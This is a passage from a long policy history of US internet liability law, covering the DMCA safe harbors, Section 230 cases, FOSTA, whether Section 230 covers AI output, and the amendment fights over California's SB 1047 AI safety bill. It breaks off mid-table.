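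The talks lasted three months. According to the committee's report, major copyright owners negotiated with major online and internet service providers, with Ashcroft assisting. The committee also "heard from" small providers, individual copyright owners, libraries, educators, broadcasters, hardware makers and consumers, but the report does not list these groups as parties to the negotiations over the services' liability. Teachers and librarians took part in separate talks on distance learning.

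Hatch presented the combined bill on April 2. Over two meetings that month, the committee adopted thirteen amendments without a dissenting vote and approved the bill 18 to 0. The Senate passed it 99 to 0 on May 14 (Young, 1999, *Congress Modifies Copyright Protections for the Digital Age*). The House passed a broader version by voice vote in August. A conference committee reconciled the two, and President Clinton signed the final bill on October 28, 1998.

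### The four safe harbors

The act's provisions on online services are now Section 512 of the Copyright Act. Section 512 bars money damages against a qualifying service that would otherwise owe them, and it limits court orders mostly to blocking specified material and closing specified accounts. Ordinary copyright law still determines whether a service has infringed, so a service that fails to qualify can defend itself under that law, including by citing *Netcom*. A company can qualify for some of its activities and not for others.

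The conduit safe harbor covers a company that merely carries other people's communications. The company must send the material automatically, and may not choose it or its recipients, change it, or keep copies longer than necessary. It has no duty to act on complaints about particular files. The operators in Litman's email example would owe nothing, which is what the telephone companies had asked for.

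The second safe harbor covers caching, the temporary storage of popular pages so that a network doesn't have to fetch them again for every subscriber. Its conditions mostly protect the site that published the page. The service must pass visitor counts back to that site, respect any password and leave the content unchanged. After a complaint, the service has to remove a cached page only if the original site has already taken the page down or a court has ordered its removal, because otherwise the system would copy it again.

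The hosting safe harbor covers material that users store on a service, such as web pages and chat room posts. To qualify, a service must not know of the infringement, must remove infringing material quickly once it learns of it or receives a proper notice, and must register an agent to receive notices. It also loses protection if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. The committee explained that a flat monthly fee would ordinarily not count as direct profit, but a fee would count if the value of the service lay in access to infringing material.

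The linking safe harbor applies nearly the same conditions to search engines, directories and hyperlinks. The committee was thinking of Yahoo, whose staff had visited and categorized over 800,000 online locations. Someone had asked whether the company would lose its protection if an editor merely looked at an infringing site. The committee answered that it should lose protection only if the site was obviously infringing.

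### Who asked for the conditions

In 2020 Senator Thom Tillis asked Litman why Congress had rejected a simpler system that would only have required services to remove files after notice. He understood that the services had proposed this system. Her answer and the committee's report show who wanted several of the additions.

| Provision | Who gained | Who asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| Conduit safe harbor | Telephone companies and access providers | Telephone companies |
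| Caching safe harbor | Access providers, with protection for the sites copied | Not clear |
| Hosting safe harbor with takedown after notice | Services, and copyright owners who want quick removal | Apparently the services |
| Linking safe harbor | Search engines and directories | Not clear |
| No duty to monitor | Services and their users | Telephone companies |
| "Red flag" knowledge | Copyright owners | Copyright owners, in return for the monitoring clause |
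| Counter-notice | Users | Ashcroft |
| Closing repeat infringers' accounts | Copyright owners | Not clear |
| Special rules for universities | Universities | Universities |

The telephone companies demanded the monitoring clause, an explicit statement that a service need not monitor its network or look for infringement. The copyright owners agreed on condition that a service that became aware of obvious infringement would have to act even without a complaint. Besides ignoring a notice, a service can therefore lose the hosting or linking safe harbor by failing to act when it knows that particular material infringes, or when it is aware of facts that would make the infringement apparent to a reasonable person. The committee called the second test a "red flag" test.

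In the committee's examples, an editor who finds celebrity photographs on a fan site has seen no red flag, because he can't tell whether the photographs are still under copyright or whether the site has a license. An editor who links to a site whose address contains "pirate" or "bootleg" has seen one. A plaintiff must show both that the service actually knew the facts and that a reasonable person would have recognized infringement from them. What the service would have found if it had looked doesn't count. It might under an ordinary negligence standard, so the services got better terms on this point than a duty of reasonable care would have given them.

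To qualify for any of the four safe harbors, a service must adopt and reasonably carry out a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances." Congress did not define "repeat infringer" or "appropriate." A service must also accommodate standard technical measures, which are tools that copyright owners and services have agreed on, in an open process, for identifying or protecting works. Because the measures need broad consensus, either industry could prevent this condition from taking effect by withholding its agreement.

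### Takedown and counter-notice

To have material removed, a copyright owner sends the service's agent a signed notice. The notice must identify the work, give the location of the copy, and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized. If it lacks essential information, a court cannot treat it as evidence that the service knew of the infringement. Services therefore did not have to act on vague complaints, and owners could get material removed without going to court.

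A service may refuse a notice, but it then loses the safe harbor for that material. If it complies in good faith, the act protects it from claims by the user, even if the material turns out to be lawful. The service therefore has little reason to check whether a notice is right. Suppose that a user pays $20 a month and a court would award $20,000 for an infringing file that the service had kept up after a notice. Even if the notice has only a 10% chance of being right, refusing it costs an expected $2,000, while the worst result of complying is losing a customer worth $240 a year.

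In April 1998, several members of the Judiciary Committee were concerned that the bill gave services strong incentives to remove material and gave the people who had posted it too little protection, according to the committee's report. Ashcroft insisted on a remedy, and the committee adopted his amendment, which Hatch and Leahy joined. A service must tell the user that it has removed the material, and the user may send a counter-notice. The service forwards the counter-notice to the complaining party and restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless that party sues first. A service that skips these steps loses its protection against the user's claims.

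The procedure requires more of the user than of the complaining party. The user must swear under penalty of perjury to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake, give contact details and consent to being sued in federal court. The complaining party must state a good-faith belief that the use infringes, but swears under penalty of perjury only that it has authority to act for the copyright owner. A lawful page can stay offline for nearly three weeks. The counter-notice procedure covers only material that a service stores for its subscribers, so the user cannot use it when a search engine drops a link to the page.

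Copyright owners won the power to get a subpoena from a court clerk that makes a service identify an alleged infringer. The Senate committee wanted clerks to issue these subpoenas quickly and as a formality. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing must pay for the resulting harm, but an honest, careless accusation carries no penalty. As the committee described its version in May, only copyright owners, their licensees and services could sue under that clause. The final act also lets the alleged infringer sue.

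### What libraries and universities won

Libraries and universities mostly sought exceptions from the ban on breaking technical locks, which was the other half of the bargain. Leahy listed their gains in the Congressional Record for May 6, 1998. A nonprofit library that did not know it was violating the ban would owe no damages, and libraries would be exempt from the criminal penalties. They could bypass a lock to decide whether to buy a work. They could also make up to three preservation copies, including digital ones, while the old law had allowed only one facsimile.

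They did not get the general exception for fair use that they most wanted. Fair use is the doctrine that allows some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism, teaching and research. Litman testified that members of Congress urged the copyright owners to accept such an exception and that the owners refused. The Senate version flatly banned breaking digital locks to gain access to a work. The conference committee adopted a substitute, under which the Librarian of Congress decides every three years which users may break which locks for lawful purposes. But the Librarian can't authorize anyone to sell the tools for doing so, so a reader who has permission to break a lock but lacks the technical skill may gain little.

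In the negotiations over Section 512, universities argued that they differed from commercial services because a professor's knowledge of an infringement might count as the university's own. Senator Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, tried to clarify the point, and the Senate committee settled for a study by the Copyright Office. The final act went further by including special rules for nonprofit educational institutions, which the U.S. Copyright Office summarizes in *The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998* (1998). If a professor or graduate student infringes copyright while teaching or doing research, the university generally keeps its protection, provided that it has received no more than two complaints about that person in three years, the material was not assigned for a recent course, and the university gives its users information about copyright law.

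Their largest success was keeping a House title on databases out of the bill. It would have given database owners new rights against people who copied the information in their databases. Libraries, educators and scientists objected, and the Justice Department doubted that the title was constitutional. Hatch tried to broker a compromise and failed. In the final debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *Digital Millennium Copyright Act* (1998), Leahy told the Senate that the bill could not have passed with the database title. These groups had not won a fair-use exception in two years of lobbying, but their objections helped to remove a whole title in the last weeks of a session, with the treaties waiting. Neither Leahy nor Hatch credited the Digital Future Coalition by name in their speeches that year, so it is hard to separate its influence from that of its members.

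### Did the industries write the law for one another?

Litman has argued since the 1980s that the affected industries write copyright law for one another. In *Copyright Compromise and Legislative History* (1987), she traced most of the wording of the Copyright Act of 1976 to agreements that authors, publishers and other parties with money at stake had negotiated and Congress then enacted. According to notes from the *29th Annual BTLJ-BCLT Spring Symposium* (2026), this practice took hold for the 1976 act after copyright lawyers hated the Copyright Office's own proposals. The office started again by encouraging the groups to negotiate the substance and often the language. In Litman's account, each party bargains for a clause that suits its current business, so the law accumulates narrow exceptions, to the disadvantage of people who took no part in the negotiations.

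Much of the DMCA fits this account. The Senate committee's list of the bill's supporters includes studios, record labels, publishers, telephone companies, computer makers and performers' unions, but no library, university or consumer group. Independent computer repair businesses got an exception that lets them switch on a customer's machine without infringing copyright. A vice president of Macrovision, a company that sold copy protection for videotapes, testified in September 1997, and the final act requires analog video recorders to comply with the technology of the same name. The studios also stood to gain from that rule, so his testimony doesn't show who asked for it. Litman adds that the administration tried to limit the number of groups taking part because it feared new demands would cause delay, and that many people affected by the law heard of it only after it passed.

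Litman's account fits other parts of the history less well. Ashcroft pressed for the counter-notice on behalf of users who had no negotiator in Hatch's talks. Members of Congress tied the two halves of the act together and devised the Librarian's rulemaking after the copyright owners refused any fair-use exception. Senator Herb Kohl, a Wisconsin Democrat, told the Senate that the negotiations had addressed "virtually every major concern" raised in them, but only the participants could raise concerns there. The record supports a somewhat weaker version of Litman's claim, in which the two industries settled the main terms on liability and legislators added protections that burdened neither industry much.

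Users did best where their interests matched those of a company in the negotiations. The telephone companies demanded the clause against compulsory monitoring because monitoring would have been impossible for them, but the clause also benefited subscribers, since the companies did not have to search their files. But when a copyright owner complained about a subscriber's page, it was in the company's interest to remove the page.

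## 1997 to 2026: what the two laws became

In 1997, while the copyright bills were still before Congress, a federal appeals court interpreted Section 230 for the first time. It had to decide whether the newsstand rule still applied to a service that had received a complaint.

### Services that knew of the harm

Kenneth Zeran ran a business from his home in Seattle. Six days after the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, an anonymous AOL user advertised T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack and told buyers to call "Ken" at Zeran's number. Zeran called AOL the same day. An employee promised to remove the post but refused to publish a retraction, and more advertisements appeared over the following days. By April 30 he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He sued AOL for taking too long to remove the posts, refusing to retract them and failing to screen out new ones.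 In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), Chief Judge Wilkinson took this account as true and still ruled for AOL.

Zeran argued that Section 230 protects services only as publishers, so a distributor that ignored a warning was still liable. Wilkinson answered that defamation law treats a distributor as one kind of publisher, and that a service deciding whether to withdraw a post is doing a publisher's job. He also thought that liability after notice would defeat the law's purpose. Each complaint would require an investigation and a quick legal judgment. People could sue a service for leaving a post up but not for removing it, so it would remove whatever anyone complained about. A service that screened posts would learn of more problems and so face more liability. And anyone who disliked a post could create the basis for a lawsuit at no cost by sending a notice.

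These practical reasons are stronger than Wilkinson's reading of the word "publisher". *Stratton Oakmont*, the ruling Congress wanted to overturn, had treated publishers and distributors as alternatives. An early critique, FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL*, argued that Wilkinson had gone well beyond the statute by finding a broad free-speech aim in a provision meant to encourage screening. Other courts quickly adopted his reading anyway. Kosseff notes that in 2002 a House committee endorsed it and described the law as protection against claims "such as negligence." A committee's opinion six years later is poor evidence of what the 1996 conferees meant, but it suggests Congress was not eager to restore the newsstand rule.

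Wilkinson noted that the person who wrote a defamatory message would still be accountable. That was little help to Zeran, who never sued the author and said that AOL had kept too few records to identify him.

Christopher Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, thinks that some later courts went too far. In *The PACT Act and Section 230* (Cox, 2020), he told a Senate subcommittee that the statute's most important words are "in part" and "development of", because a service that helps to develop illegal content should lose its protection. In *Section 230*, a retrospective on the law, he complains that courts have protected platforms that seemed complicit, and cites a case against Backpage, a classified-advertising site.

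Other courts have narrowed the law, sometimes oddly. One recent ruling denied immunity to Citizen Observer, a platform that passes on tips. The court reasoned that because the company did not review or edit the tips, the claims did not treat it as a publisher. Prodigy, by contrast, had lost its defense because it did moderate. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, rejects the Citizen Observer ruling outright.

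### Takedown notices in practice

Less than a year after *Zeran*, Congress gave copyright owners the kind of notice system that Wilkinson had warned against. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined how it worked. They surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen online services and copyright owners. They also hand-checked a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests that a public archive had collected over six months, almost all of them sent to Google Search.

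In 4.2% of the sampled requests, the material the sender wanted removed plainly did not match the copyrighted work, which would be about 4.5 million requests across the whole set. Another 28.4% raised questions about their validity, for example because the use might have been fair. The researchers could judge only what the notices and links showed, so some of these requests may have been valid. In a separate sample of requests to Google's image search, mostly from individuals and small businesses, about 70% were doubtful, but one prolific sender accounted for much of that share.

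The interviews support Wilkinson's prediction more directly. Some services said they removed material even when they doubted the complaint, because they did not want to risk losing the safe harbor. Users rarely sent counter-notices, so the remedy that Senator Ashcroft had won for them did little. Some large services also went beyond the statute, filtering uploads or giving copyright owners tools to remove files themselves. These private arrangements gave copyright owners some of the monitoring that the telephone companies had kept out of the law.

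Copyright owners had complaints of their own, especially about the "red flag" test for obvious infringement. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) explains that courts used the clause against compulsory monitoring to limit the test. They held that a red flag must point to specific infringing material, because otherwise a service that was only generally aware of infringement would have to search for it. An owner who knew that a site was full of pirated films still had to identify each one.

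In May 2020 the U.S. Copyright Office concluded, in *Section 512 of Title 17*, that the balance Congress intended had tilted against copyright owners. It criticized the courts' narrow reading of red-flag knowledge and their lenient treatment of services' policies on repeat infringers. It suggested that Congress clarify particular terms but did not propose replacing the system. This conclusion is compatible with the takedown study, which concerns mistakes about individual files, because a system can remove too many lawful pages and still fail to stop a pirated film from reappearing.

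### *Cox v. Sony* and the value of a safe harbor

The Supreme Court further weakened the copyright owners' position on March 25, 2026, in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. In 2013 and 2014, record labels sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices about customers who were sharing music files. Cox's policy gave each customer thirteen strikes. Over those two years, it closed 32 accounts for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills.

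An appeals court had ruled in 2018 that the company did not qualify for the safe harbor, because it had not reasonably carried out a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts. A jury then awarded the labels $1 billion, just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. The appeals court threw out the damages but upheld the finding of contributory infringement, reasoning that the company had kept serving customers it knew would infringe.

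All nine justices voted to reverse. Justice Thomas wrote for seven of them that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way. A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it, but not merely by showing that the provider knew about the infringement. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that the Court dismissed the labels' argument that this rule would leave the safe harbors with no effect. The Court reasoned that the safe harbors are only defenses and create no liability.

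Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox Communications should win but wrote that the new rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence." Access providers now have little reason to close anyone's account, since they face almost no liability if they don't. Ochoa adds that the majority relied on cases about products, such as videocassette recorders, whose makers had no further contact with buyers, whereas an access provider has a continuing relationship with its customers and can learn which of them infringe.

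Sotomayor's point applies beyond copyright. Companies meet the conditions of a safe harbor to avoid liability, so they have less reason to meet them if a court later narrows that liability. The 1998 condition on closing accounts depended on court-made rules on contributory infringement that Congress never wrote into the statute.

### FOSTA and the split among internet companies

By 2017 the main target of Section 230's critics was Backpage. A Senate investigation had found that the site edited sex advertisements before publishing them, deleting words that suggested a person was a child. In August 2017 Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to let victims and state officials sue sites that assisted sex trafficking. The bill later became part of the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, known as FOSTA.

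The Internet Association, a trade group whose members included Google, Facebook and Twitter, condemned the bill the day it appeared. According to Mondaq (2017), it called the bill "overly broad" and predicted frivolous suits against legitimate companies. Congressional aides told Kang of the New York Times (*In Reversal, Tech Giants Back Sex Trafficking Bill*) that the companies had declined an invitation to comment on the text before its introduction. The association endorsed an amended bill on November 3, three months after condemning the original and in the same week that Facebook, Google and Twitter testified about Russian propaganda in the 2016 election.

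The amendments changed two liability terms. The original text covered "knowing conduct" that assists trafficking, which might have reached a site that knowingly ran a page without knowing that traffickers used it. The new text covered knowingly assisting, supporting or facilitating trafficking. The amendments also required state officials to base their suits on federal law, so companies would not face a different definition of the offense in each state.

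Smaller companies did not follow the association. Evan Engstrom, director of the startup trade group Engine, told The Hill (*Internet companies announce support for revised sex-trafficking bill*) that changing Section 230 was an "existential threat" to startups. He thought the hearings had forced the big platforms to choose their battles. Kang also reported that rival companies, including Oracle, HP and Disney, backed the bill. Public pressure and commercial rivalry probably mattered as much as the new wording, since the amendments were modest. The ACLU (2017) welcomed them as meaningful improvements but still opposed the bill because it feared companies would respond by removing lawful speech. Congress passed the law in March 2018, and President Trump signed it on April 11.

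Prosecutors and victims hardly used FOSTA. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by Congress's audit office, counted at least 11 federal criminal cases from 2014 through 2020 against people who controlled commercial-sex platforms. Only one used FOSTA's new crime. By March 2021 no court had awarded a victim damages under the part of the law that created that crime, and the only claim had failed. Officials said older statutes worked well enough. The Justice Department had seized Backpage on April 6, 2018, five days before FOSTA became law.

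Companies reacted much more strongly. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements two days after the final vote in Congress, and other platforms moved overseas, which made it harder for police to gather evidence. *FOSTA in Legal Context* (2021) concludes that the law's effects on policy far exceeded its effects in court. The sex-worker-led group Hacking//Hustling surveyed 98 people who worked online and 38 who mostly worked on the street. The Daily Dot reported that 72.5% of the online respondents who depended on the income said it had become less stable, and 33.8% reported more violence from clients. The survey had no comparison group and included only people the organizers could reach, so it documents harm but doesn't measure how common that harm was.

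*Can Platform Accountability Reduce Sex Trafficking?*, a preliminary draft by Zeng, Chen and colleagues, offers some contrary evidence. They compared prices on a site where clients review sex workers. After the law passed, prices for the youngest workers rose 7% to 17% relative to those for older ones, which they interpret as a fall in the supply of minors. But the site did not list anyone as under 18, so they had to infer age from reviews. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that closing Backpage and Craigslist's personals had no effect on the number of trafficking cases. The closures and the law came within weeks of each other, and neither study can fully separate their effects.

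### Does Section 230 cover what an AI model writes?

Section 230 protects a service only against claims over information from "another" content provider. Courts therefore have to decide how much a service can do to its users' material before the result counts as its own. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a review by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes several rulings.

| Case | What the service did | Result under Section 230 |
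|---|---|---|
| *Force v. Facebook* (2019) | Suggested Hamas content to users | Protected |
| *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019) | Recommended groups and sent notifications | Protected |
| *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) | Recommended a dangerous "challenge" video to a child | Not protected |
| *Ryan v. X* (2024) | Moderated content with generative AI | Protected |
| *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) | Enhanced or revised advertisements | Depends on the facts |
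| *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026) | Allegedly generated fraudulent advertisements with AI | Not protected if the allegations are true |

*Bouck* is the closest case to one about a chatbot's answers. According to Katten (2026), the court held that Section 230 would not shield Meta if its tools "literally" generated the images and text of the advertisements. The ruling came early in the case and concerned advertisers' material rather than a conversation with a model.

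Lawyers who favor protection describe the model as a neutral tool. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter argue that its output depends on what the user asks for, and that it works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful. Another argument is that a model only remixes what other people wrote in its training data. The Daily Journal replies that this argument should fail if a false statement did not exist until the chatbot produced it, and cites law professor Eugene Volokh's observation that all human speech rearranges words the speaker has encountered.

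The statute's text favors the opponents. A company whose model composes a false accusation is responsible at least "in part" for creating it, even if a user's question prompted it. GZERO Media reports that Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 argument that such output would fall outside the law. Cox and Wyden also opposed extending their law to chatbots that year. The neutral-tool argument is stronger when a model only sorts or quotes users' posts. A summary of customer reviews falls between these cases.

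As of August 2026, courts had yet to settle how Section 230 applies to generative AI products, according to Crowell & Moring. The question remains open partly because companies have avoided it. When a radio host sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to an embezzlement scheme, the company won under ordinary defamation law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that OpenAI did not invoke Section 230 because it had no need to risk an unfavorable ruling. In 2023 Senator Hawley tried to deny generative AI the law's immunity through a bill, but Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected and blocked it, according to Fortune (2025). Since developers cannot count on Section 230, they have a reason to seek protection in new legislation.

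### How far the two laws are a guide to AI bills

The internet laws are a good guide to what can happen to liability terms after enactment. Courts gave "publisher" a meaning that no member of Congress had explained in debate, and that meaning governed for decades. Congress took 22 years to restore even a narrow set of claims, through FOSTA, and did so only after Backpage had become notorious. An immunity in an AI bill could be just as hard to withdraw, even if its sponsors regard it as a temporary measure for a young industry. *Cox v. Sony* also matters for AI bills that offer a safe harbor, because a developer will accept burdensome conditions only if it expects to lose lawsuits without the protection. Nobody yet knows how often courts will find AI developers negligent.

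FOSTA is also a fair guide to coalition politics. A small change to the bill's knowledge standard gave the largest companies a reason to stop opposing it, while startups and civil-liberties groups remained opposed for their own reasons. AI companies have also divided over liability bills.

The comparison is weaker on who caused the harm. Both laws protect an intermediary from responsibility for what someone else wrote or copied, and in principle the injured person can still sue whoever did it. When a model acts on its own or invents a falsehood, there may be no other wrongdoer, so immunity for the developer could leave nobody to pay. The developer also chose the training data, tested the system and decided to release it, while AOL had no part in making the T-shirt advertisements.

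Misuse is a closer match, because if a criminal uses a model to plan an attack, the developer can argue, like Cox Communications, that it sold a general service with many lawful uses. But a developer can often train a model to refuse certain requests and still serve the customer, while an access provider would have to cut off a household's internet connection to prevent infringement.

The arguments from free speech and scale do not transfer well to catastrophic risk. Wilkinson feared that services would delete lawful posts because they could not judge millions of messages. A frontier developer releases a few major models a year and can test each one beforehand. Excessive caution has drawbacks here as well, but a requirement to secure a model against theft does not remove anyone's speech.

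Notice and takedown also depends on someone spotting the harm, complaining and having it stopped before it grows too large. That is a reasonable expectation for a pirated song, but if a model helps someone release a pathogen, most of the damage may occur before anyone knows whom to notify. Neither internet law offers much guidance on enforcement before harm occurs.

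## 2024: California's SB 1047 and the fight over liability for catastrophe

Enforcement before harm occurs was central to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the most expensive AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February, the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The legislators, sponsors and companies involved left an unusually full record of how the bill changed between versions and why.

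### What the bill first required

The bill applied to "covered models", defined at first mainly as models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March text, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the largest models of the time had probably used about a tenth of that. By June the training also had to cost more than $100 million. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

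Before training, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a dangerous capability. A developer that could do so certified this under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most other duties. Otherwise, it had to secure the model against theft, create a way to shut it down and write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for danger and prevent critical harms. A marked-up draft on LegiPlex shows that legislators softened the test early on, from reasonably excluding a danger to providing "reasonable assurance" that it was absent. They defined reasonable assurance as less than full or practical certainty.

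A senior officer had to certify compliance every year, also under penalty of perjury. The certificates went to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, which would issue safety guidance and advise the Attorney General on violations.

Only the Attorney General could enforce the bill's safety duties. A first violation carried a civil penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labor, and later violations up to 30%. By the committee's account, the Attorney General could get a court to order a model shut down or deleted only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The penalties had no such condition, so the state could fine a developer for an inadequate protocol before anyone was hurt.

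The bill created no private right of action, but a savings clause preserved existing rights to sue, including for negligence. The bill also let courts disregard corporate structures designed to avoid liability, which partly addressed Shavell's problem of companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause.

### Sponsors and opponents

In California, an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means it helps draft the bill and argues for it. Three public-interest groups sponsored SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was the advocacy affiliate of a non-profit that had organized a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Economic Security California Action wanted to reduce a few companies' control over cloud computing, and Encode Justice was a youth movement.

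Fortune (2024) reported that the Center for AI Safety received money from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker tied to effective altruism (EA), a movement particularly concerned about extinction risk. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, dismissed the bill's supporters as "EA just doing EA things."

Supporters outnumbered opponents in the legislative committees' lists. In April, the Senate committee listed 41 organizations in favor and 9 against. For the June 18 hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) listed 39 in favor and 19 against. Two more groups opposed the bill unless amended, and EFF and Oakland Privacy offered support if legislators amended it.

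These counts are a poor measure of influence. Many supporters were small AI companies or research groups, while a single opponent such as TechNet represented many large companies. The new opponents in June included associations of fuel retailers, land title insurers and traffic barricade firms. None of these groups trains frontier models, so they probably joined through the coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber).

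Most of the largest developers also opposed the bill. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist that spring, according to KQED.

Opposition also came from outside industry. In August, CalChamber (2024) publicized letters against the bill from academic AI researchers and from Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee. Lofgren had compared online services to mailmen in the 1995 debate on Section 230.

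### Startups and open models

The trade groups told legislators that compliance costs and penalties would make AI too risky a business in California, especially for startups. Wiener replied that the bill imposed duties only on a handful of developers spending over $100 million on a model, and that the vast majority of startups would have no new duties. He was right about direct duties, but the opponents had a better argument about indirect effects. Many startups build on open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior) anyone can download and alter. If liability made a company like Meta stop publishing weights, those startups would lose the models they build on. A Meta executive made this argument in a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, and also complained that the bill relied on "standards that do not exist".

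A developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies or control what people do with them. CalChamber (2024) argued in April that liability should therefore rest with the user who intended harm. Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation, quoted in Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, objected that developers would bear "indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training".

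The supporters had two replies. In June the Assembly committee limited the shutdown duty to models and modified copies that the developer controlled, and assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would contain no "immutable kill switch." On misuse, the supporters relied on foreseeability, arguing that publishing a model's weights was itself careless if the developer could tell before release that a few days of retraining would make the model give advice on weapons.

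The committee's figures show why it was hard to decide when a developer should stop being responsible for modified copies of its model. Leaked and possibly unreliable specifications suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI's guidance indicated that fine-tuning, meaning further training on new data, begins to change a model's behavior after roughly 200,000 tokens, one part in 65 million of that total. Yet the June text left the original developer responsible for a modified copy until someone had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power that made a model subject to the bill. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide range of fine-tuning.

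One industry complaint led to a stricter bill. CalChamber had called the pre-training safety determination a "catch-22" because a developer could not test a model before it existed. The committee agreed that the provision was confusing and removed the exemption based on it, so every developer of a covered model had to write a protocol and assess the model's risks. Wiener accepted the committee's amendments at the June hearing, transcribed by CalMatters.

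### The August amendments

In July, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sent legislators a letter offering to support the bill if they amended it. The bill left the Assembly's fiscal committee on August 15 with extensive changes. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, explains them on behalf of one of the sponsors. The table compares the June text with the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

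| Term | June text | August text | Who had asked or complained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care | Trade groups, about liability for misuse that developers could not foresee |
| Yearly certification | Under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, no perjury clause | Trade groups, about criminal liability |
| Regulator | Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | Existing state agency, with a nine-member board | Anthropic |
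| Civil penalties | For any violation | Only for harm or imminent risk | Anthropic |
| Court orders | Only for harm or imminent risk | For any violation | Not clear |
| Fine-tuner becomes a developer | Above 3 × 10^25 operations | Same, if it also costs over $10 million | Open-source developers |
| Outside audits | Certificate before release, from 2028 | Yearly audit, from 2026 | Future of Life Institute |
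| Publication | Protocols go to the division | Edited protocols and audit reports go to the public | Not clear |
| Uniform public prices | Required | Removed | Startups and larger companies |

The change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care shifted the legal test from the model's safety to the developer's conduct. A company that ran every test its competitors ran but got ambiguous results might be unable to give reasonable assurance that its model was safe, yet a court could still find that it had taken reasonable care. The final text listed factors for courts to weigh, including the quality of the company's protocol, whether the company followed it and how it compared with those of similar developers. None of these was conclusive, so following a protocol did not create a safe harbor. The bill still banned the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm,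 however carefully the developer had behaved.

Removing the perjury clause mattered less than one might expect from the argument over it because, as Calvin pointed out, existing law on filing false documents with a public agency would still apply. The change did end the specific threat that opponents had cited when warning of criminal liability for developers.

The revised bill reversed the June text's enforcement terms by requiring harm or an imminent threat for penalties but no longer for court orders. Calvin described the change to court orders as a return to ordinary California law, under which a judge grants an injunction only against a threat of irreparable injury. The Attorney General could still go to court over a missing protocol, but could not collect a fine for it unless the violation created an imminent threat. A developer that expected at worst an order to comply would have had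 less reason to comply early.

The penalties had also shrunk. The final text based them only on the cost of computing power, so the maximum penalty for a first violation involving a model trained with $100 million of computing power would be $10 million, or 2% of the $500 million damage threshold for critical harm. Any stronger deterrent would have had to come from damages, including punitive damages, which the Attorney General could seek and the bill did not cap.

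The $10 million threshold for fine-tuning mainly protected fine-tuners against later changes by regulators. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million, so anyone who crossed the computing threshold had already crossed the dollar one. But from 2027 the state agency could change the computing threshold, and computing would get cheaper. No agency could change the $10 million figure, which is why Calvin called it permanent. Read literally, the bill also counted a fine-tuned copy as a "derivative" of the original only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which excluded the most common kind of modified copy. This was probably a drafting error, since Calvin's overview describes only relief for the person doing the fine-tuning.

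The amendments also benefited public-interest groups. In April, when the bill only suggested outside audits, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, argued that large technology companies "should not be grading their own homework". The final version made audits mandatory two years earlier than the June text would have, although an auditor could no longer hold up a release by withholding a certificate. Published protocols, even redacted ones, also gave outsiders something to check.

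### Requests that legislators refused

On August 21 Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version it had proposed, and that the benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. The letter also lists the changes Anthropic sought but did not get. Trade groups and public-interest groups had requests refused too.

| Who | Request or objection | Final text |
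|---|---|---|
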